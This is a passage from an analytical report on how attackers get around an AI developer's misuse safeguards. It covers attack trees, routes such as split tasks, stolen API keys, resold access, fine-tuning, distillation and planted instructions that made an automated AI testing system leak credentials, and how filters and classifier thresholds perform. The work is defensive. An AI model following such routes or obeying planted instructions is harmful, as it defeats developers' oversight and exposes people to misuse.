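Schneier's example of a safe follows the same pattern. Bribing the person who knows the combination costs $20,000. Paying that person a higher salary raises the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief hires thugs to make threats instead. Schneier makes the same point about encrypted e-mail. People worry about the length of the key, but he compares lengthening it to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, because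 stealing a password is far easier than breaking the encryption.

If the developer holds every channel to the chat app's standard of 300 hours, even 80 hours is far too little. Bans and account checks add about 20 hours to the two ordinary routes, so defeating the refusals and filters would have to take around 280. The fine-tuning route would also have to take more than 300. The developer has found this through analysis on paper, while the design is still easy to change.

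### Guessed hours and shared steps

Small errors in a tree's guesses can change which safeguard seems best to tighten first. In the original tree, it was the fine-tuning checks. But if defeating the refusals and filters takes 40 hours instead of 60, the route through the cloud partner takes 45 hours, less than any other, and tightening the fine-tuning checks first would gain nothing.

*Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from Shostack + Friends Blog, complains that guidance on AI risk often tells readers to estimate how likely an attacker is to do something, when they may know no more about it than its writers. It is better to estimate the hours of effort an attack would take, because a red team can later measure them. Until an estimate has been measured, the developer should write it as a range, and should first test the estimates that could change the order of the routes.

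Another problem is that two routes share the 60-hour step of getting past refusals and filters. Suppose the developer has added both controls, so the goal takes 80 hours to reach, and somebody then publishes a jailbreak that cuts the 60 hours to 5. The route through an ordinary account now takes 25 hours and the one through a partner takes 28, so a single jailbreak has greatly shortened two routes that seemed to be separately protected. The fine-tuning checks would still take 130 hours to pass, but attackers would have little reason to try when the other routes are so much faster.

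Shared steps can also help the defender. With both controls in place, improving the filters so that they take 100 hours to defeat raises the time for the two routes to 120 and 123 hours. The time needed to reach the goal therefore rises from 80 hours to 120, the full 40 hours that the developer added. If the developer had improved the filters first, that time would have stayed at 50 hours.

Sums at AND nodes need care for the same reason. If an attack requires the model's help with two separate tasks, a careless analyst will twice count the 60 hours needed to get past the filters, though someone with a universal jailbreak spends those hours only once. The analyst should mark any step that two branches share and check whether doing it once is enough for both.

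Taking the minimum also assumes that attackers know which route takes the fewest hours. A novice who has never heard of fine-tuning may spend 80 hours in the chat app, or give up, even when a 50-hour route is available. The tree can therefore underestimate the time an attacker needs, which is a reasonable way for a safety estimate to be wrong. Missing routes cause the opposite error. Adding a branch at the top of the tree can never raise the minimum, so leaving one out can make the safeguards look stronger than they are, but not weaker.

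### Catalogues of known attacks

Shostack's chapter recommends checking a finished attack tree against a library of known attacks. For AI, the best-known libraries include MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 and the material from OWASP, a software security foundation. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This gives teams a shared vocabulary for describing attacks.

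OWASP's *Input threats* is more like a manual, and describes the purpose, conditions of use and limitations of its controls. For example, limiting how often someone can query a model makes experimentation slower and more expensive and gives the defender time to notice. OWASP recommends a limit for each user and possibly another for all users together, since a group can spread its attempts over many accounts. An assessor can therefore ask whether the tree's 18 hours for surviving bans assumes one account or fifty.

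A catalogue of attacks is useful only if it fits the reader's role. Shostack + Friends Blog separates organisations that train a model, those that run someone else's and those that only call one over an API, and finds ATLAS better suited to the last two. The hypothetical developer trains its own model and sells access to companies that call it, so it needs material for both model trainers and API users.

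The larger gap is that much of this work concerns attacks *on* an AI system, such as copying the model or extracting private data, in which the victim is the owner or an innocent user. Only part of it covers misuse by a paying customer. OWASP's input threats all begin with an input crafted by the attacker, so they don't include a banned customer who comes back through a reseller and asks a plain question. A developer that checked every entry could still miss the easiest way around its safeguards.

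### How much do threat modellers miss?

Methods for mapping attack routes miss a lot, according to the few studies that have tried to measure this. At the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Mead and colleagues had more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, try three methods: a light version of STRIDE, Persona non Grata, and Security Cards, a deck of physical cards that prompts a group to think about attackers' motives, resources and methods. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft-maintenance app or a drone, then did the same with another method and the other system. The researchers compared the results with threats that professionals had identified.

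No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. STRIDE's results varied greatly between teams. Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but their results also varied a lot. Persona non Grata turned up a narrower range of threats but gave the most consistent results. Teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat, so repeating the same method with more people might not have uncovered them.

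Scandariato and colleagues studied only STRIDE. They had 57 final-year master's students in computer science use it to analyse an online newspaper publishing system. The researchers concluded that the method is not difficult to learn but takes a fair amount of time, and that many threats go undetected.

Experienced people may do better than students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes a case study by Stevens and colleagues in which 25 practitioners used a technique borrowed from military strategy and produced very accurate results, as experts had in other studies. But accuracy measures only whether the listed threats are real, so a perfectly accurate list can still leave out half of the important ones. All these teams also worked on fairly conventional systems, and there is little reason to expect a language model to be easier to analyze.

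The findings support using several methods, because the methods fail in different ways. Mead expected that merging Security Cards with Persona non Grata would give a more consistent and complete view than either alone. The Software Engineering Institute reviewed twelve methods and recommended none over the others, leaving each project to choose according to its needs. The hypothetical developer could sensibly use STRIDE to cover the diagram and abuse cases to cover the people, then use the tree to compare the routes found by both.

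They also support using reviewers who work separately. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to add whatever they think of, and repeating this, possibly for months. The reviewers should come from different fields. Mead's combined method calls for buyers or users, engineers and security experts to take part in the same exercise. The developer would do well to add someone who has dealt with fraudulent accounts and someone from the cloud partner.

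When teams work separately, the overlap between their findings also gives a rough idea of how many routes are still missing. If one team finds ten routes and another finds eight, with five in common, they have 13 between them. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so perhaps it finds about half of all routes. Its eight would then imply a total of 16, with three still unknown. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. For attack routes, the estimate is probably too low, since both teams will find the obvious routes and may overlook the same obscure ones. It is still better than the usual practice of stopping when nobody has any more ideas.

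Many people can help find attack routes, but arranging the routes into a map may not suit a large group. Shostack describes a team building attack trees for American elections that gathered a very large set of threats through reading, brainstorming and original research, then tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session. The session didn't work, and individuals built the trees instead. The developer should collect routes from as many people as it can and have one person, or a very close-knit team, draw the map.

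## Which routes does the map need to include?

A team that has only thought about jailbreaks will keep finding jailbreaks, whichever mapping method it uses. An inventory of routes that people have tried elsewhere helps the hypothetical developer look for other kinds. The inventory below describes each route by the safeguards it avoids and lists those that still apply. It includes the remaining safeguards because, as *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains, developers layer their controls to limit the damage when one fails.

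| Route | Access it needs | Safeguards it avoids | Safeguards that still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | Ordinary account | Refusals and filters that go by a request's apparent purpose | Account checks, logs, later review |
| Work divided among conversations | Ordinary account | Anything that judges one exchange at a time | Review of the account's whole history |
| Work divided among accounts or models | Several accounts, perhaps with several companies | Review of any single account | Links between accounts; warnings from other companies |
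| Stolen credentials | Somebody else's key or login | Identity checks, bans | Refusals, filters, an owner who notices odd use |
| False identity | Account opened with false details | Identity checks, regional blocks, bans | Refusals, filters, monitoring |
| Resold access | Account with the reseller | Identity checks, sometimes logs | Refusals, filters, detection of the reseller |
| Abuse of a vetted programme | Membership, or a member's login | Filters that the programme relaxes | Vetting and the programme's own logs |
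| Insider | Staff permissions | Potentially all of them | Limits on permissions, internal logs |
| Fine-tuning service | Business account | Refusal training | Checks on examples; filters around the changed model |
| Released weights | A download and suitable computers | Everything around the model | Refusal training, until someone removes it |
| Stolen weights | A way into the developer's systems | Everything around the model | The same, plus security before the theft |
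| Imitation | Usually many accounts | All of them, once the copy exists | Limits and detection while the copier collects answers |
| Cloud partner | Account with the partner | Whatever the partner leaves out | Refusals and any filters the developer runs itself |
| Connected tools | A system that can act through other software | Filters that read only the conversation | Limits on what each tool may do |
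| Planted content or tampered parts | Influence over something the system reads or installs | Checks on account holders | Tool limits, output filters, software checks |

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 threat report. Because the report describes selected cases, it can show that a route exists but not how often people use it.

### Ordinary use

The simplest way to disguise a request is to hide what it is for. The weapons cell in Yemen concealed its goals and the products that would use its software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. Another actor, based in China, claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector while using Claude to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system.

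Some requests get through without any disguise. In two cases involving venoms and toxins, Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through, as intended. The company designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were researchers studying new compounds that could become either painkillers or poisons. These cases therefore don't count as bypasses, but they suggest that the requirement the classifier was built to meet may be too narrow. The developer should record that problem separately, because better filters won't fix it.

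Harmful work is harder to catch when it is split into smaller tasks. An Iranian actor used free accounts to build surveillance malware, breaking projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* argues that overseers should watch how an AI agent's plan evolves over a long task, not just each answer.

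Even a complete account history may show only part of the work. The operators of one dating-app scam used Claude for the conversations, a second model to suggest replies to their human workers and a third to edit pictures. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used tools from five AI companies, including to design explosive devices. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND study, warns that when people probe several models, the signs look ambiguous on their own and form a pattern only when someone combines them.

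Public rankings of safeguards mostly cover this group of routes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's rankings, covers widely accessible jailbreaks. A model could rank well there and still be easy to access with a stolen login.

### Unauthorised or improper access

An API key is a string of characters that tells the service which customer is paying. A thief can sell a stolen key or use the model for free, and the activity will appear to be the owner's. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The filters still read every request, but the identity check doesn't help, because the business it approved is honest. Anthropic says the thieves took all of these keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own. The map therefore has to include computers that the developer doesn't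 own.

False identities weaken bans as well as identity checks. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Someone with thousands of accounts in reserve would need far less than the 18 hours that the hypothetical developer's attack tree allows for surviving bans.

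Resold access puts many people behind one account. Anthropic found a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Any judgement about "the account holder" was meaningless. (Some resellers cheat their customers too. One group sold cheap access to Claude, supplied a different model and stole the buyers' logins, which it sold to other resellers.)

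Another case shows which safeguards still work when access is resold. A platform gave life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve a covert way to use Claude. It went through a service with *zero data retention*, meaning the provider keeps no record of what users write. This avoided the regional block and much of the later review. The biological classifier still worked, and Anthropic found the platform after the classifier blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

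Programmes for vetted users need their own entry because their members may get capabilities that the public version blocks. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes. Anthropic's report so far describes only failed attempts to gain access. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model without success.

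Outside testers can be a target for the same reason. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI, the company behind Grok, has given external evaluators a version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, in one case for more than five weeks. Evaluators need that access to find out what a model can do, but it would make an evaluator's stolen login far more useful to an attacker than a customer's.

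The map also needs to include insiders, though threat reports drawn from customers' accounts are unlikely to reveal them. If an employee can switch off the filters, the only remaining safeguards are the controls on that employee.

### Changed or copied models

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, so the map should include a fine-tuning service even if nobody has yet misused it. The fine-tuned model still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can inspect the customer's training examples, test the resulting model and leave the filters in place. If the developer exempts fine-tuned models from the filters, perhaps because business customers complain about false alarms, this route bypasses almost every safeguard.

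A developer loses these options once it releases a model's weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential layer of protection because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later ones. The paper describes a range from fully open weights, through access for vetted researchers, to models available only through an API. People already combine guarded models with ones they run themselves. An actor whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research had Claude build software for planning attacks on air defences, then connected the software to a second model on an internal network, where no provider could filter or log what that model did.

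Stolen weights leave the developer in much the same position, except that only the thief has them at first. People disagree about how much this matters. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that if extremists got hold of current models, biological risk would rise only somewhat. It treats theft of future models that could greatly speed up AI research as the bigger concern, because a developer whose work can be stolen immediately has little room to put safety first. On that view, theft is the most important route, and a company with excellent filters could still be neglecting it.

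Imitation, or distillation, uses a model's answers to copy its abilities without using its weights. It is a normal technique when the model's owner agrees, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing it covertly to Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and it has an interest in the accusation because it competes with these companies.

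If they are right, a filter that looks for dangerous subjects could miss this route, because the copiers mostly wanted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and their questions could be harmless. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. The time to act is while the copier is collecting exchanges, when the volume of requests and the links between accounts may reveal the copying.

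### Third-party paths

A cloud partner may run the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, one of several compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), required the company to document how its models would meet its standard even in a partner's environment. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but the requirement was sensible. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that filters and the monitoring of end users may also be relevant to companies that build products on a model. These companies may not all use such safeguards, so an assessor should find out which ones do.

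Connected tools let a model search files, run programs or use other services, so it can cause harm through its actions as well as its answers. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a popular kit for connecting models to other software, that let attackers run code of their choice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing the agent and its tools together, including whether people can interrupt the system, instead of testing the model alone.

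An attacker doesn't always need an account. A criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed. The system then disclosed its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. A follow-on campaign used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A map that lists planted content and stolen credentials only as separate routes would miss that the first can lead to the second.

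Attackers can also tamper with components before they are built into an AI system. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and were still finding some a year later. In late 2022 somebody uploaded a fake version of a component of PyTorch, widely used software for building AI, and it collected private data from the machines that installed it. Incidents like these usually harm whoever installs the component, so they belong on this map only where they could let someone get harmful help from the model, for instance by exposing a key or disabling a filter.

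### One model, four maps

GovAI's third recommendation is for companies to report whether their safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model, because safeguards may differ between platforms and classes of customer. GovAI also observes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and omit some of the others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. An assessor who tested only the model could see no difference between the hypothetical developer's four channels.

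They look quite different once the same routes are drawn on each:

| Route | Chat app | API | Fine-tuning service | Cloud partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work divided among conversations | The developer can review the whole account | Many people's requests may arrive under one customer's name | As for the API, and the changed model may refuse less | Entries go into a log that nobody reads |
| Banned person returns | Has to pass the identity check again | Can use a customer's app, where the developer checks nobody | Has to pass as a new business | The partner doesn't have the list of bans |
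| Stolen credentials | One person's login | A business's key, with room for heavy use | A key that may also open the customer's changed models | The partner has to notice and cancel them |
| Retraining the model | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed, unless the partner adds the service |

A ban from the chat app delays the former employee with a grudge. With the API, they can sign up to another company's app that runs on the model, and the developer may never learn their name. The developer will hesitate to ban the API customer, because that would cut off a business and all of its honest users. Customers might solve this by attaching a code to each request showing which of their users sent it. The chat app doesn't need such a code, and the code wouldn't help with the partner's unread log.

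So the developer can learn little about the others from a good result for the chat app. Improving the model's refusals would help on all four maps, though perhaps least on the fine-tuning map, because customers can train the refusals away.

GovAI's word "major" keeps the work manageable. A phone app and a website with the same filters, checks and logs can share a map. A reasonable rule is to draw a separate map for any deployment that differs in who checks the user, which filters run, who reads the logs or whether the customer can alter the model. By that rule the developer has more than four deployments, because the unfiltered copy it lends to outside testers and the version its own staff use each need a map.

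Assessors need to map the routes through older models too. Anthropic found that a researcher outside the US had used Claude over several weeks to plan experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models robustly block such work, but the researcher used only two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. Still, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these models, which an assessor who looked only at the newest model would have had no reason to expect.

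### When a refused user goes elsewhere

The bird-flu researcher ended up using weaker models from the same company. Others switch to a competitor. The developers of the covert platform for life scientists built it to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes such *substitution* as a race over whether the attacker first gives up, attracts enough attention to get caught, or finds a model that is weak enough. It concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest advanced models that people can reach.

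The invented figures for the novice, given earlier, illustrate how this affects the value of safeguards. The attack takes 350 hours with an openly downloadable model, 220 with a competitor's jailbroken model and 200 with the developer's own model unguarded. For simplicity, we assume that each company's safeguards either completely prevent the attacker from getting help from its model or add no time to these figures.

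| Whose safeguards hold? | Fastest option left | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | The developer's model | 200 |
| Only the competitor's | The developer's model | 200 |
| Only the developer's | The competitor's model | 220 |
| Both companies' | The downloadable model | 350 |

The developer's safeguards alone delay the attack by 20 hours, and the competitor's alone don't delay it at all. Together they delay it by 150 hours. If each company considers only what its own safeguards achieve while the other's are weak, both may decide the effort isn't worthwhile, and the attack will still take 200 hours. Now suppose somebody releases a downloadable model that makes the attack possible in 210 hours. Even perfect safeguards at both companies would then add only ten hours.

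One response is that a single developer shouldn't restrict its users much, since determined people will go elsewhere and the restrictions will burden honest ones. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* takes a moderate form of this view. It would protect physical chokepoints first, invest in technical safeguards and give defenders early access to new models, keeping broad restrictions on access as a last resort. It makes a likely exception for open-weight releases, which it calls a really hard case. Overly strict controls can also drive legitimate work into channels with less oversight, as Homeland Security News Wire warns about biology. But physical chokepoints are much less useful in the hypothetical developer's case, because someone breaking into a network may need only a computer, not the materials that a biological weapon requires.

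The argument from substitution also assumes that people lose nothing by switching, but they often do. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5 and gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Fable's safeguards displaced the attempt, but they also protected the abilities that Zhipu had wanted first. One of the two models Zhipu moved to was also Anthropic's, and a developer can hardly excuse weak safeguards by pointing to alternatives that it sells itself.

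Some companies' safety frameworks have allowed for easing safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level of capability without such safeguards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls this understandable under competition, but objects to letting competitors make that choice and proposes that governments set binding rules instead. Binding rules are the better answer to the situation in the table above. Each company's safeguards are worth most when its rivals' safeguards hold, and a common rule can give each company some assurance that they will.

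Until such a rule exists, the developer's duty and the risk to society need separate assessments. The duty concerns help that the developer's own model gives, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make that help harmless. The hypothetical developer's requirement therefore leaves competitors' guarded models out of the baseline, but a claim about risk to society has to count them. If attackers need 300 hours to get around the chat app's safeguards and only five to get around those of a rival's model, the developer can truthfully report that it met its requirement, but not that it has delayed attackers by 300 hours.

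The extent to which substitution undermines the safeguards also depends on the attacker. A novice, for example, may not know which other model to try. RAND (2026) expects that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group can work around these barriers, so detection is also necessary.

When a developer releases a model's weights, that model becomes an alternative that weakens every other developer's safeguards. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. This test is stricter than asking whether similar help already exists. The added strictness is justified because a release is permanent, whereas a company that sells access can tighten its filters later if it misjudged the alternatives.

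## Where can controls be placed, and what does each one stop?

With a map for each channel, the hypothetical developer can decide where along the routes to put its safeguards. It can choose from eight *control points*, which are places in making, offering or using a model where a safeguard can act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by function. The Forum wrote it for biology, but most of it applies to cyber attacks too.

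| Control point | Function in the Forum's taxonomy | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Capability limitation | Lasts until someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Training for refusal | Behavioural alignment | Lasts until someone trains it away |
| Weight security | Left out | Has nothing left to protect |
| Account and identity checks | Access control | Gone |
| Input and output filters | Detection and intervention | Gone |
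| Limits on tools and fine-tuning | Access control (tools only) | Gone |
| Monitoring and bans | Detection and intervention | Gone |
| Barriers outside the model | Supporting ecosystem | Still there |

Whether a safeguard remains after someone downloads a model's weights depends mostly on where it runs. The Forum distinguishes *model-level* safeguards, which change the model itself, from *system-level* ones, which surround it, and *societal-level* ones, which operate elsewhere. Only model-level safeguards are included in the downloaded weights.

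In July 2025, refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs were the only controls in every Forum member company's safety framework. The Forum still marked identity checks on users as experimental or proposed.

### Training data

A developer can keep dangerous text out of the training data, so the model never learns what an attacker would ask about. This helps against every route of attack, including theft and misuse by staff.

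To test the idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on the full data and the others on filtered data. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final phase. In the milder version, a classifier re-examined the documents flagged in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

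The filtered models did much worse on dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as existing methods that developers apply after training.

O'Brien and colleagues describe several limits of their work. They tested harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, on models weaker than others of the same size. A filtered model could still use the information if someone gave it a document that contained it, so filtering is less effective for a model that can search the web. Also, 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing, perhaps costing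 tens of thousands of dollars, which is around the novice's $30,000 limit and well within a criminal group's budget.

Later studies support filtering as a way to keep knowledge out of a model, but their findings differ on how easily someone can put it back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to be kept out, and tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights. When whole documents were removed, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When only the medical tokens within documents were removed, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing tokens also did less damage to the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject, for the same loss of medical ability.

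Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that a filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. When they also suppressed medical knowledge throughout the original training, catching up took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. Both figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies used models of different sizes and covered different subjects. They also measured different things, since Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it questions. A developer can't tell from either result how much training would undo the filtering in its own model.

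*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. It concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining, but its runs lasted only 293 steps, so the question remains open. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model. Undoing this took as many steps as undoing strict filtering.

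These studies all used biology or medicine. It is hard to know what to remove from a cyber model's training data, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it. The Forum sees a similar problem in biology, where text that helps with vaccines may also help someone modify a pathogen, and adds that a model can infer dangerous abilities from harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest accommodating honest specialists by letting trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of the removed material. The hypothetical developer, whose customers mostly write software, decides against filtering.

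### Training for refusal

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals and by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The model keeps this training wherever it runs, including on the cloud partner's systems. It can also refuse honest users whose requests only sound dangerous.

Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves the underlying ability in place, as the Forum notes, so a jailbreak or further training can restore access to it. In one automated test on chemical weapons, described below, a model relying on its own refusals turned down only 14% of jailbreak attempts. O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo existing protections of this general kind with a few hundred retraining steps or fewer. Refusals alone are therefore a poor basis for releasing a model's weights.

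### Weight security

The Forum's taxonomy leaves out protection of the model itself. To protect it, the developer limits which employees and machines can access the weights, encrypts stored copies and monitors for large transfers out of its network. Customers barely notice these measures, which mainly inconvenience the developer's own researchers.

Weight security covers only theft, but the other controls depend on it, since a thief with a copy can ignore everything around the model.

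### Account and identity checks

Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return, and they deter people who would rather not attach their name to a request. They do little to stop someone with a clean record or a stolen login. The Forum says they also harm honest users by adding friction, reducing privacy and excluding people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Blocking whole countries is even cruder, because people can hide where they are and sanctions lists don't match the actual threats well.

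Checks on users can also widen access. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets life science professionals use several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Without good checks, a developer may have to treat everyone alike. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

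A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few partners it knows. The Forum warns that monitoring becomes harder as access expands, so good results from the first stage may not last.

### Input and output filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. Staff write a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of allowed and blocked content in many styles and languages, and the company trains classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, staff rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers. In this design, the input classifier reads only the request, and the output classifier reads only the answer, which it can cut off partway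 through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype of this design. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although some people did extract harmful information. The prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

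The improved version was tested with automated attacks and refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, not on the version that had this modest effect on users.

One participant seemed to have bypassed the prototype completely. The classifiers had worked, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. The software around a filter therefore needs as much testing as the filter itself.

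*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in the earlier pair of classifiers, which could miss an exchange whose harm was clear only when the request and answer were read together. A single classifier that read both did better. Red teams found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 requests, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though two is a small number to base a rate on.

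Reading each exchange as a whole took 50% more computing, so the final system works in stages. A *probe*, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger check that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

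Anthropic was testing its own product, and such results depend on who takes part. For an intermediate version, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in full detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Filters cover every request sent through the developer's machines, including requests from a stolen account or to a fine-tuned model. They are weaker when each request looks harmless by itself.

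### The safety margin

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Suppose the hypothetical developer receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and considers two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about blocking | 90 of 100 | 500 |
| Quick to block | 99 of 100 | 20,000 |

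The threshold that blocks more readily stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 19,500 more harmless ones. That trade-off may be reasonable if one harmful answer could shut down a hospital. Harmful requests are so rare that even at the threshold that blocks less readily, 500 of the 590 blocked requests are harmless. A single flag is therefore weak grounds for banning anyone.

Anthropic's safety margin amounts to choosing the quicker threshold. For Fable 5 the company made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In its account of the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

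- *Prohibited*, such as ransomware: the classifiers aim to block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in: also blocked for now.
- *Low-risk dual use*, such as scanning publicly accessible systems: often allowed, but the margin catches a large fraction.
- *Benign*, such as debugging: blocked only by mistake.

Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) at launch that the model would initially block some benign requests. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to stop a reported jailbreak and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging as a result.

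Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research because it still doesn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design.

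A better classifier can miss fewer harmful requests and also block fewer harmless ones, while moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Anthropic says its new version still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a different threshold.

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. If one request in 200 concerned chemistry or biology and all the false alarms fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would be 10% for the scientists making them. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, since Anthropic says that model may answer most of them. The weaker model then needs safeguards good enough for those requests.

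### Limits on tools and fine-tuning

A model that can act through other software needs limits on those actions. The developer can give it only the files and network access a task requires, and have a person approve anything serious. These limits still work when every filter fails to detect a user's harmful purpose, because the model can't, for example, delete a database it can't reach. They also make the assistant slower for honest customers and interrupt them more often. The Forum proposes similar limits on access to specialised biological design tools, but finds it difficult to say which uses to permit.

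Checking the examples a customer submits for fine-tuning is an inadequate safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, data filtering kept working, but *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, quickly failed. An honest customer could therefore accidentally weaken a model's safeguards with examples that any reviewer would approve.

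### Monitoring and bans

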